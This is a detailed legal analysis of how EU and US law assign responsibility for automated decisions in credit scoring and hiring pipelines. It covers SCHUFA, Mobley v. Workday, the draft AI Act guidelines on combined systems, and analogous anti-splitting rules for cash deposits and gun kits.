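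- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

The Court therefore held that calculating a person's credit score is automated decision-making when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person.

The judges also considered what would follow if they treated the score only as preparation for the bank's decision. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had not made a decision. The bank might owe her one but could not give it, because a bank generally does not know how the agency calculates its scores. The judges saw this as a gap in legal protection and a risk of "circumventing" Article 22.

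The AI Act is more lenient about preparatory tools, but its exemption for them would not cover a credit score, because scoring people is profiling.

The judgment allowed SCHUFA to keep producing credit scores if one of the three justifications applied. The obvious candidate was a German statute on scoring. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this was enough, because the statute regulated the *use* of a score and not its creation. The Court of Justice left that question to the German judges.

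The test's weakness is that it depends on what the customer does. The same score is a decision when it goes to a bank that follows it, but perhaps not when the bank treats it as one fact among many, and the agency may not know which kind of bank it is dealing with. New York's hiring law has a similar weakness, but a regulator can check part of the European test by counting how many people with low scores still got a loan. A high refusal rate would be strong evidence that the bank follows the score, but not proof, since people with low scores often have low incomes too, and the bank might have refused them anyway.

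### The explanation owed for a €10 phone contract

SCHUFA settled who may have to explain a score, and a later Austrian case dealt with how to explain it. A mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

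An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not given CK enough information, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. A second court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges behind those values. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company had told the truth.

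In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union gave CK a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a bare formula nor a description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell a customer that her score would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

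A company can't refuse a person's request for information simply because the answer contains trade secrets. It must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. This removes an excuse that SCHUFA used against OQ, but CK had to wait more than five years after winning in Austria to learn what she was entitled to.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

In April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases brought by drivers for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. The question in these cases was whether the company's own staff or its software had made the decision.

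Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without speaking to them. It said its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case after the software flagged it. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, the judges found that Uber had not shown this work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". They had no example of the team talking to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to close the account. The EU agency Eurofound reports that the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence and its reliance on trade secrets. The law firm BDK Advokati notes in *Uber judgment* that the court upheld three drivers' complaints but found too little to support a fourth driver's.

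In the three cases, the court also treated several other processes as automated decisions, including allocating rides, calculating prices and scoring how likely drivers were to commit fraud. The court largely granted the drivers' requests for information, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the rulings. Uber was slow to comply. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

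The court expected Uber to prove what its reviewers did. This matters more than the wording of the test, because only the company has the evidence. If an applicant in New York could make an employer show how often and why its recruiters departed from the score, a superficial review would be much harder to defend.

### The Commission's plan to reword Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a fully automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The Commission put this change in a separate bill from its amendments to the AI Act, so the amending regulation of July 2026 left Article 22 unchanged.

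The proposal would not help a scorer that denies making decisions, because it keeps the concept of a decision that SCHUFA relies on. It would make the contract justification easier to use. That justification refers to a contract between the person and "a" controller, so a credit agency could argue that the customer's contract with the bank is enough. People would keep the right to ask for human intervention and to contest the result.

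### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday instead of the employers he had applied to. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and that every one of them rejected him. One application went in at 12:55 a.m. and the rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* gives the history up to December 2025, and court filings and news reports cover the rest.

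| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | Mobley sues in federal court in California |
| January 2024 | Judge Rita Lin dismisses the complaint but lets him amend it |
| July 2024 | She allows claims about discriminatory effects and dismisses those about intentional discrimination |
| May 2025 | She provisionally lets older applicants join the age claim as a group |
| July 2025 | She includes applicants assessed by HiredScore, a product that Workday had bought |
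| December 2025 | She approves a plan for notifying applicants |
| June 2026 | She allows claims under California law and a federal disability claim |
| September 2026 | The plaintiffs seek class action status |
| November 2026 | Workday opposes this and asks her to break up the age group |
| 9 March 2027 | Hearing on both of Workday's requests |

American discrimination law applies to employers, and Workday argued that it only sold software. But the statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a company can be an agent if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting candidates. It made no difference that software carried out the function, because earlier courts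 had considered what the employer delegated rather than how the agent did the work.

She also described vendors that would not be agents. If an employer sorted workers by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removed everyone over 40, neither the maker of the spreadsheet software nor the provider of the email service that sent the rejections would have taken part in the choice. Workday was different because, according to the complaint, its tools recommended some candidates and rejected others.

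The judge's main argument resembles the European court's in SCHUFA. She asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that secretly designed its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Without a rule making agents liable, neither company would be liable, because the employer did not know and the vendor was not the employer. In SCHUFA, the bank made the final decision without knowing how the score worked, while the credit agency knew but said it had not made the decision.

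The comparison is limited because Mobley's surviving claims concern effects, and an employer can be liable for those without knowing how its software works. Judge Lin dismissed his own claims of intentional discrimination in the same order, because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. For the surviving claims, employers could be liable even if the vendor were not, so the value of holding the vendor liable is mostly practical. Each employer rejected Mobley for only one or a few jobs, so no single employer's records would necessarily show a pattern, but all of them used Workday.

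The order only allowed the complaint to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, and nobody has yet proved that Workday's software rejected Mobley. In June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Judge Lin also allowed a claim that the software screened out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment history. Workday replied that its tools look only at job qualifications and make no hiring decisions.

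### Three features from two companies

In its November 2026 filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday relies on the division of its product into parts. The plaintiffs challenge three features. One compares a résumé with the job advert, another measures how well an application fits the job, and a third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It calls itself a vendor "that made none of the decisions" in dispute.

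Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI assessed the overwhelming majority of the more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim. The plaintiffs' statements cover 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs reported being rejected or hearing nothing back from employers in both groups.

The identical outcomes are weak evidence that the features did no harm. People seldom join a lawsuit about a job they got, so their statements would mostly describe rejections whatever the software did. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of all applicants to both groups of employers. But the figures raise a problem for the plaintiffs, because fewer than one in five of those employers had switched on a challenged feature.

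In 2025, Workday argued that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms. Judge Lin included it in the group anyway and postponed the objection to the stage the case has now reached. Her decision will be an early test of whether two developers' products sold under one name count as one practice.

### Four suppliers and no dominant score

The retailer's pipeline is harder for these courts to assess than a credit score, although the retailer's own position is easier to settle. If no recruiter looks at an application before the interviews, the retailer's rejections are solely automated, and Article 22 applies to it even without SCHUFA. If the retailer adds a recruiter who approves the agent's list in a few minutes, the Amsterdam rulings suggest that Article 22 will still apply.

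Article 22 is much harder to apply to the suppliers. SCHUFA held the data, ran the calculation and was itself a controller. A supplier whose software the retailer runs on its own applicants usually processes data on the retailer's instructions, or never handles it, so Article 22 may not apply to the supplier even if the software's output determines who gets an interview. On the day of the judgment, the Hamburg data protection commissioner compared AI systems to credit agencies. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports the commissioner's view that organisations often use both to prepare decisions. That comparison supports applying Article 22 to an AI company that assesses people as a service, but it gives less support for applying it to one that only sells the tool.

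The "draws strongly" test also works better for some arrangements than for others. Suppose four suppliers each provide a service that passes 80% of applicants, and that the results are independent. The employer could invite only applicants who pass all four, or anyone who passes at least three.

| Employer's rule | Rejected after failing one given test | Rejected after passing it | Rejected overall |
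|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all four | 100% | 49% | 59% |
| Pass at least three | 49% | 10% | 18% |

If applicants must pass all four tests, every fail leads to rejection, so the employer draws strongly on each supplier's result and all four suppliers may be making decisions. If three passes are enough, a fail leads to rejection only about half the time, well short of the "almost all cases" in SCHUFA. Perhaps none of the suppliers is then making a decision, although their four results together determine every outcome. If the employer made the tests stricter, so that the three-pass rule rejected 59% of applicants, a fail would lead to rejection 82% of the time, and a court could reasonably rule either way on whether the suppliers were making decisions.

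A court could respond by treating the combined result as the score. Whoever adds up the four results would then be in SCHUFA's position. In the retailer's pipeline, that would be the company that controls the agent ranking the applicants. This approach fits the judges' concern about circumvention, but the retailer would owe applicants an explanation that depends on facts held by its suppliers, which was also part of the problem in SCHUFA.

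*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* makes that difficulty the retailer's responsibility. The judges held that complexity does not excuse a controller from explaining its decision. To tell an applicant that she would have got an interview if the parser had recognised her foreign diploma, somebody has to rerun the whole pipeline with the diploma included. The parser's supplier cannot do that, but the retailer can if it has kept the data and the same versions of each tool, which its contracts would need to secure in advance.

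Under Judge Lin's reasoning, the parser resembles the spreadsheet, since it records facts without recommending anybody. The pattern checker is closer to Workday's software when it flags live applicants. The general-purpose agent is the hardest case because it performs the function that made Workday a possible legal agent, but its supplier excluded hiring in its documents and may not know that the retailer uses it for that. Agency normally requires both sides to agree to the relationship, so this supplier has a better defence than Workday, which advertised that its software could move candidates forward automatically.

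The retailer would still be liable as the employer for discriminatory effects, but an applicant has to identify the practice that caused them. Under Title VII, the federal ban on discrimination by race, sex and other grounds, a court may treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if the plaintiff shows that its elements can't be separated for analysis. Software that logs the output of every stage makes the elements easier to separate, so good records could prevent applicants from challenging the process as a whole while giving them better evidence about each tool.

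A group lawsuit would be even harder. Mobley could sue one company because the same vendor's name appeared on every application. If 100 employers had each assembled a hiring pipeline from different suppliers' tools, an applicant rejected by all of them would have no common defendant.

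## Does the EU's draft rule on combined systems close the gap?

The Luxembourg and San Francisco cases began after someone had been refused a loan or a job. The European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 apply earlier, when a company works out whether the AI Act's high-risk duties cover what it is about to sell or use. The volume on Annex III contains a rule aimed at systems split into separate parts, and it would treat the retailer's four hiring tools as one high-risk system. The draft is much less clear about which company would then owe the duties.

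### Paragraph 75

Under paragraph 75 of the draft, the European Commission would classify several AI systems within a more complex one as a single AI system if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. The stated aim is to stop companies from avoiding the high-risk class through system design, so "split architectures are assessed as a whole". This is an aggregation rule, which requires an authority to judge separate parts or steps together.

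Under the draft rule, a combination of parts set up for a listed use such as recruitment is high-risk. Parts that would qualify for an Article 6(3) exemption by themselves, for instance because they do only preparatory work, lose it when the whole system influences key aspects of the decision. The rule also covers agents that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. It applies regardless of how many companies supplied the parts.

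The Act itself has no such sentence. Article 6(3) cancels its exemptions only when the system profiles people, so a provider could argue that the Commission has invented a second case, which guidelines cannot do. The best reply is that paragraph 75 is about what counts as "the AI system", which has to be settled before the exemptions are considered. The Act's definition of an AI system sets no limit on the number of parts. The exemptions are also meant for systems that do not materially influence a decision, and the Commission wants providers to read them in that light.

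Paragraph 90 restates the rule less carefully. There, the European Commission denies the exemption to a part of a complex system that influences a decision, or to a part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". The second case has no condition about influence or purpose. On a literal reading, a tool that detects duplicate CVs would become high-risk as soon as an agent could call it, whatever the agent did with the result. This looks like a drafting mistake, since the paragraph also cites paragraph 72, which covers a different subject. The Commission could fix it by repeating paragraph 75's condition about a high-risk purpose.

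### Why adding a reviewer does not help

Several laws let a company take a tool out of scope by putting a person between the software and the outcome. Paragraph 70 rules this out for the Annex III list. According to the European Commission, only the intended purpose determines whether a system is on the list, and a person who checks the output does not change that purpose. Human oversight is also one of the duties the Act places on high-risk systems. If adding a reviewer took a system out of the high-risk class, a company could escape all the other duties by meeting this one.

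Under paragraph 71, the reviewer's role can help to show that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory, but the hiring examples suggest that this leaves only a narrow opening. In one example, a system checks applicants' backgrounds and issues risk scores or alerts, for instance about unexplained gaps in employment. The system is high-risk because its output heavily influences who advances in practice, even though a caseworker formally reviews the files. An evaluation need only appreciably influence the process, for example by producing a shortlist, and does not have to determine who gets the job.

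### The retailer's pipeline under the draft

The retailer uses a résumé parser, a pattern checker, a summariser and a general office agent, which ranks 1,000 applicants and invites the first 100 to interviews. The classification takes three steps:

1. The retailer has set the tools up to filter applications and choose interviewees, which are listed uses.
2. The tools' joint output is the ranking, and the ranking decides who gets an interview. The four tools therefore count as one high-risk system.
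3. Paragraph 76 preserves the exemption for some procedural and preparatory functions. They must be "genuinely separable" from the high-risk system, and they must not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. The parser structures the records that the agent compares, so it loses its exemption.

Suppose the retailer adds three more tools that the European Commission lists as exempt. One sends emails acknowledging applications, one books interviews, and one checks professional accreditations against official registries and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed".

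| Part | Exempt alone? | Does its output reach the ranking? | In the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé parser | Yes | Yes, as records | Part of the high-risk system |
| Summariser | Arguably | Yes, as paragraphs | Part of the high-risk system |
| Pattern checker | Only when it audits past decisions | Yes, as flags | Part of the high-risk system |
| Office agent | Needs no exemption, since it has no listed use | It produces the ranking | Part of the high-risk system |
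| Accreditation check | Yes | Only if the agent uses the result | Depends on the set-up |
| Acknowledgement emails | Yes | No | Still exempt |
| Interview booking | Yes | No, it runs after the choice | Still exempt |

Whether the accreditation check feeds into the hiring decision depends on how it is set up. In the Commission's example, HR or legal staff follow up any problem. If the retailer's agent instead used the same check to move every "not confirmed" applicant to the bottom of the list, a lawyer whose name the registry spells differently could lose an interview without anybody noticing.

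Paragraph 75 probably also covers the sorting rule that moves applicants with career gaps to the bottom of the list, which the profiling override misses. An AI system normally includes the ordinary software around its model, and the parser and the rule together filter applications. The retailer could object that paragraph 75 refers to several AI *systems* and that the sorting rule contains no AI. The wording allows both readings, but covering the rule better fits the aim of preventing avoidance.

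### How much influence is material?

"Materially", "key aspects" and "genuinely separable" are vague, but the European Commission cites recital 53, under which a system has no material influence if it has no impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision. An employer could test this by blanking the diploma field in a sample of applications and rerunning the pipeline. If the list of invitations changes, the parser affects the outcome. By this test, almost every tool that works before the ranking belongs to the high-risk system, and the separable tools are mostly those that work after it or beside it.

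The test is hard to reconcile with the exemption for a tool that organises CVs in a searchable database. If the parser misses a foreign diploma, a recruiter who searches for applicants with degrees will miss that person, just as the agent would. The Commission could answer that the recruiter can still open other CVs, but few recruiters will do so when there are 1,000 applications. An employer could therefore keep the parser exempt by replacing the agent with a search box, and some applicants would be no better off.

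### Which company intended the combination?

None of the four suppliers says its tool is meant for this pipeline. Read alone, paragraph 90 would make the parser high-risk, and its supplier responsible for it, because of something a customer did later. That conflicts with paragraph 78, where the European Commission has providers assess the intended use before they sell a system or put it into service.

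The two paragraphs are consistent if each company is responsible for what it intended. A supplier that sells a stand-alone parser keeps its exemption, but it cannot claim one if it advertises the parser as the front end of an automated ranking, because it then intended the combination. Software companies often publish lists of the products theirs connect to, which an authority could use as evidence of intent.

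The retailer did intend the combination, and it can become the provider in two ways. First, a company that builds an AI system for its own use is that system's provider, and a retailer that connects four tools and runs them in its own HR department has arguably built one. Second, the retailer can become the provider through Article 25.

### Who becomes the provider under Article 25

Article 25 governs responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system. Its first paragraph, which Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces, applies to distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties. The European Commission summarises the three situations in which one of them takes on a provider's obligations:

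- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The last situation fits the office agent, because its supplier excluded hiring and the retailer uses it to rank applicants. The retailer would then take on the provider's duties, including risk management and technical documentation, for software that another company wrote.

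Article 25(2) helps somewhat by requiring the original provider to cooperate with the new one and supply the necessary information, technical access and assistance. But this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Under paragraph 12 of the draft's general part, a supplier of general-purpose software stays out of the high-risk class by consistently excluding high-risk uses. The same exclusion, properly worded, could therefore keep the agent out of the class and free its supplier from helping a customer that ignores it. This is fair to the supplier, which told its customers not to do this, but bad for applicants, because the company that owes them protection may be unable to find out how the agent ranks people.

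Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that the Act's rules on cooperation cover input suppliers as well as a system's operators. The retailer could invoke Article 25(4) against the suppliers of the parser, checker and summariser. It could also try this against the agent's supplier, since the exclusion in Article 25(2) lifts only the duties in Article 25(2). An open-source parser might not be covered, because Article 25(4) exempts most tools published under free and open-source licences.

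The European Parliament and Council's July 2026 amendment made breaches of these duties, set out in Article 25(2) and (4), punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. A supplier that refuses to explain how its parser handles foreign diplomas could therefore be fined, but only from December 2027, when Article 25 starts to apply to Annex III systems.

The amendment also divides supervision between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model if the same corporate group makes both the system and the model, with some exceptions. If the office agent comes from the laboratory that trained its model, the AI Office would supervise the agent as sold, while a national authority would supervise the retailer's pipeline. An investigation into one applicant's rejection might need to involve both authorities.

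The Commission has promised guidelines on Article 25 but had not published them by early December 2026. The amended Act requires them but sets no date. In December 2025 the Commission included value-chain responsibilities among the subjects it would cover in 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* also lists guidelines on substantial modification among the Commission's plans. A footnote in the May draft describes the Article 25 guidelines as in preparation.

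### Agents that choose their own tools

The retailer connected its tools in advance, so somebody could draw a diagram of the pipeline before it ran. Some agents instead pick their tools while they work, from a catalogue that may change weekly. Classification happens before the system goes into service, when its provider may not know which tools the agent will use.

This does not affect the classification of an agent sold for hiring, because that purpose is on the list whichever tools the agent calls. The difficulty is meeting the duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), written a month before the draft, concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently satisfy the Act if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Part of the problem is distinguishing adaptation that the provider planned for from a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment.

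A hiring agent's switch from one parser to another is a planned change if the provider tested and documented both. If the second parser appeared in the catalogue last week, the provider has no written agreement with its supplier and has probably never tested it. The practical answer is to limit a high-risk agent to an approved list of tools. Article 25(4) seems to push providers that way, although it never mentions agents.

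A general office agent is a harder case. Suppose a manager at the retailer asks one for the five best applicants, and it finds a parser, reads the files and sorts them. These linked actions serve a listed use, but the agent's supplier excluded hiring and nobody at the retailer set the agent up for it. If the request changes the agent's intended purpose, it makes the retailer the provider of a high-risk system. If the request is only misuse, there is no high-risk system and the other applicants have no protection under these rules. A single request seems too slight to change what a system is for, but a department that does this for every vacancy has plainly given the agent a new purpose. The Commission does not say in the draft at what point between these two cases the purpose changes.

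Systems already in use when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, and changing tools complicates this exemption too. If an agent is designed to choose whatever tools it needs, its provider could argue that the design stays the same even after every tool has changed.

### A combination that only the retailer knows about

Only the retailer knows that it has connected the four tools. The EU database contains the exempt ones but not the connection.

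In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing registration for systems that claim an Article 6(3) exemption. The EU's data protection authorities advised against this in January 2026. The European Parliament and Council then kept the duty, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but cut two items from the form, a short summary of why the system is not high-risk and a list of the member states where it is available. The provider must still name the system, describe its intended purpose and state which exemption applies. Authorities can still ask for the provider's written assessment.

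The deletion saves little work, because the provider has to write out its reasons in the assessment anyway. It also makes the database less useful, because an official or journalist who finds the parser registered as a narrow procedural tool no longer sees those reasons, and only an authority can demand them.

The start date of the registration duty is slightly unclear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 49*, a copy of the registration article, gives 2 August 2026, and the amendment did not postpone that part of the Act. But it did postpone Article 6, which contains the exemptions, until December 2027 for Annex III systems. It would make little sense to require a provider to register its reliance on an exemption that does not yet apply, so the duty probably has no practical effect before then.

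The European Commission encourages organisations to check the database before they buy a system. This could help a careful retailer, because a supplier's claim of exemption is a warning that the tool has not been built to high-risk standards. The combined system would appear in the database only if the retailer registered as a provider. According to Springlex's *Information to be submitted upon the registration of high-risk AI systems* (2024), the retailer would then have to give its name, address and contact details and keep the entry up to date. A retailer that does not know it is a provider, or avoids finding out, will not register.

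Paragraph 75 mainly improves an authority's chance of winning the argument about the definition. To illustrate with invented probabilities, suppose an authority has a 2% chance of noticing the pipeline and a 50% chance of then pursuing it, and that the draft raises its chance of winning from 40% to 90%. The overall chance of a penalty rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. With a €15 million fine and the costs assumed earlier, compliance is cheaper for the retailer only if that chance exceeds about 1.3%, so avoiding the rule would still save it money. If the chance of noticing also doubled to 4%, the overall chance would be 1.8% and compliance would be cheaper. A better definition may therefore change little unless somebody can see the pipeline.

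### How much legal weight the draft has

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but the draft came out three and a half months late. According to Arthur Cox, a law firm, the Commission had agreed in principle on 7 May to postpone the high-risk duties. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. No final version had been found by early December, so the paragraphs on combined systems could still change.

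Even the final guidelines will not be binding, so an authority that fined the retailer would have to justify the single-system approach from the Act itself. The Court of Justice might be sympathetic, given its concern about circumvention in SCHUFA. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) still expects the guidelines to influence regulators, and the amended Act requires member states to take them into account when enforcing its penalties.

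The Commission has a stronger instrument, the delegated act, which it can use to change the conditions in Article 6(3). A delegated act is binding and takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. If the Commission wrote the rule on combined systems into those conditions, suppliers would find it harder to argue that it had invented an exception, though they might still dispute whether its power extends that far.

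### Objections to the rule

Nannini and colleagues summarise work from before the draft that found the Act poorly suited to systems that adapt and delegate, because it assumes separate products, stable risks and fixed roles. Paragraph 75 largely answers the complaint about separate products, but not the one about roles. On roles, CERRE similarly observes that AI value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's categories. In the Act's defence, Article 25 lets a company's role change when its conduct changes, so a retailer can move from deployer to provider. But the Act does not make several companies jointly responsible for one pipeline.

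Nannini and colleagues also think providers should start by listing an agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, rather than by classifying its architecture. A retailer that made this list would quickly discover that its four tools choose interviewees, so the advice complements paragraph 75. It helps less when a company does not realise it is a provider, because the company then has no reason to make the list.

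Nannini and colleagues report that The Future Society, a non-profit group, concluded that the technical standards that will explain how to meet the high-risk duties "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". If so, paragraph 75 would place pipelines under rules that do not fit them. However, the Act's own requirements would still apply. According to European Parliament Research, most of the standards were still in development in October 2026, so there is time to improve them.

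Businesses can fairly object to the burden. When the EU institutions postponed the high-risk duties, they accepted that compliance was costing more than they had expected. Under paragraph 75 and Article 25, a shop that connects four cheap tools could owe the same documentation as a specialist software company, despite having less expertise and less access to the code. The amendment reduces the burden a little by letting all small and medium-sized firms use a simpler quality management system. An employer can avoid becoming a provider by buying a finished hiring product from a company that accepts the duties. That would favour large vendors selling complete products over small ones selling single parts, but it would also give a rejected applicant and the authority one company to question.

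## How do other laws stop people splitting to stay under a limit?

Lawmakers dealt with splitting long before the European Commission drafted its rule on combined AI systems. People have split cash deposits to avoid bank reports, sold pistols as boxes of parts and divided a ring road into 15 projects. Four laws from other fields judge such parts together, but each requires an authority to prove something different: why somebody split the whole, how easily the parts go together, what they do in combination, or who combined them.

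### Cash deposits just under $10,000

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, which uses the reports to look for money laundering and tax evasion. A bank adds up a customer's cash transactions within a single day, so two $6,000 deposits on the same Tuesday trigger a report. This rule requires no proof of motive, but a customer who knows about it can avoid a report by depositing $9,900 on Tuesday and $9,900 on Wednesday.

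In 1986 Congress made this kind of splitting, called "structuring", a crime. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* bans breaking up a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person also breaks another federal law or the illegal activity exceeds $100,000 in a year.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). According to the Court, Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a $160,000 blackjack debt at a casino in Reno, Nevada, and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report the cash but could take a cashier's cheque without a report. It lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. Banks also have to report large cash transactions, so he bought cheques for less than $10,000 each, all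 from different banks.

A jury convicted Ratzlaf, but the Supreme Court reversed the judgment. At the time, the law punished only people who broke it "willfully", and the judges held that the government had to prove he knew that splitting the cash was illegal. Congress responded by removing the word. According to TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the watchdog for the US tax service, the government now has to prove that the person split the transactions, knew that banks had to report cash above $10,000, and intended to prevent the report.

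This definition covers people with legally earned money. In the Ratzlaf case, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg described a business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week because she thinks a report would make a tax audit more likely. Others might fear burglars or want to hide their savings from a former spouse. Ginsburg compared them with people who sensibly and lawfully avoided an 1862 tax of two cents on cheques of $20 or more by writing two cheques for $10. The business owner and the cheque writer both stay below a line on purpose, as French firms do when they stop at 49 employees, but Congress has made it a crime to split deposits to avoid a report.

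Bank records show the pattern of deposits but not the reason for it. TIGTA found that the tax service's criminal investigators usually seized the money based on the pattern and interviewed the owners afterwards. The auditors drew a random sample of investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which agents had used civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property without a conviction. In 252 of the 278 investigations they could classify (91%), they found no sign that the money came from a crime or was part of one, apart from the splitting itself. The tax service had identified tax violations in only 21 of those 252, and the government kept $17.1 million in the other 231. Owners gave realistic explanations in 54 investigations, and in 43 of those the auditors found no evidence that the agents had considered them.

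The 91% is a share of the cases that agents chose to pursue this way, not of everyone who splits deposits. Agents who found drug money would probably have used the money-laundering laws instead, so those cases would not be in the sample. Many of the 252 owners may have meant to avoid a report. But the seizure programme's stated aim was to disrupt criminal enterprises, and the intent test did little to identify them.

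The tax service changed its policy in October 2014 and stopped seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, unless the case was exceptional. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in 2015. Richard Weber, who led the service's criminal investigators, replied to the audit that his staff had never broken the law, which does not distinguish between legal and illegal money (Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*). The main objection to the law is that it makes no such distinction.

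Convictions for structuring now seem to be rare. *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a page from TRAC, a research group that tracks federal enforcement, showed four for part of fiscal year 2026. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that his department was considering higher reporting thresholds and might take account of how long a bank had known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

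An intent test would be even harder to apply to the retailer's hiring pipeline, because companies routinely connect software from different suppliers, whereas a long run of $9,900 deposits is unlikely to be a coincidence. An authority would need emails or design documents showing that the retailer kept the four tools separate to stay out of the high-risk class. A retailer that had never thought about the AI Act would not violate the rule, even though its applicants would be ranked in the same way.

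### A pistol in 21 minutes

American gun law covers some unassembled products even if no one proves the seller meant to evade it. Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, gun dealers must hold a licence, keep records and check buyers' backgrounds, and manufacturers must mark each gun with a serial number. The Act defines a firearm as a weapon that will fire, is designed to fire, or "may readily be converted" to do so. It also counts the frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism, as a firearm by itself.

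Some companies sell kits for building a gun at home. Several argued that a kit was not a firearm, so they sold kits without licences, background checks or serial numbers. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), police sent about 1,600 of these untraceable "ghost guns" to the federal government for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. Police may have submitted a larger share of the guns they found, but that probably doesn't explain all of the nearly twelvefold rise.

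In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) adopted a rule that extended the Act to kits that a buyer can readily turn into a working gun. The agency considers how long the work takes, how easy it is, what expertise and equipment it requires, and whether the buyer can get any missing parts. Manufacturers and home gunsmiths sued, arguing that the Act could never cover a kit. Two lower courts agreed with them, but the Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two.

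Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion relied heavily on one product, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit. In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit built a semi-automatic pistol from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and YouTube videos. Gorsuch compared it with a starter gun, which fires blanks at sporting events. The Act expressly counts starter guns as weapons, although an unskilled person can take most of an hour to convert one to fire bullets. Since the kit took no more work to convert than a starter gun, it was also readily convertible.

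The challengers' best argument was that Congress had mentioned a "combination of parts" when it defined bombs and silencers but not in this definition. Gorsuch answered that the narrower wording could still cover some kits. Providers could raise the same objection to the Commission's draft rule. An American judgment does not bind EU courts, but the Commission could borrow its reasoning.

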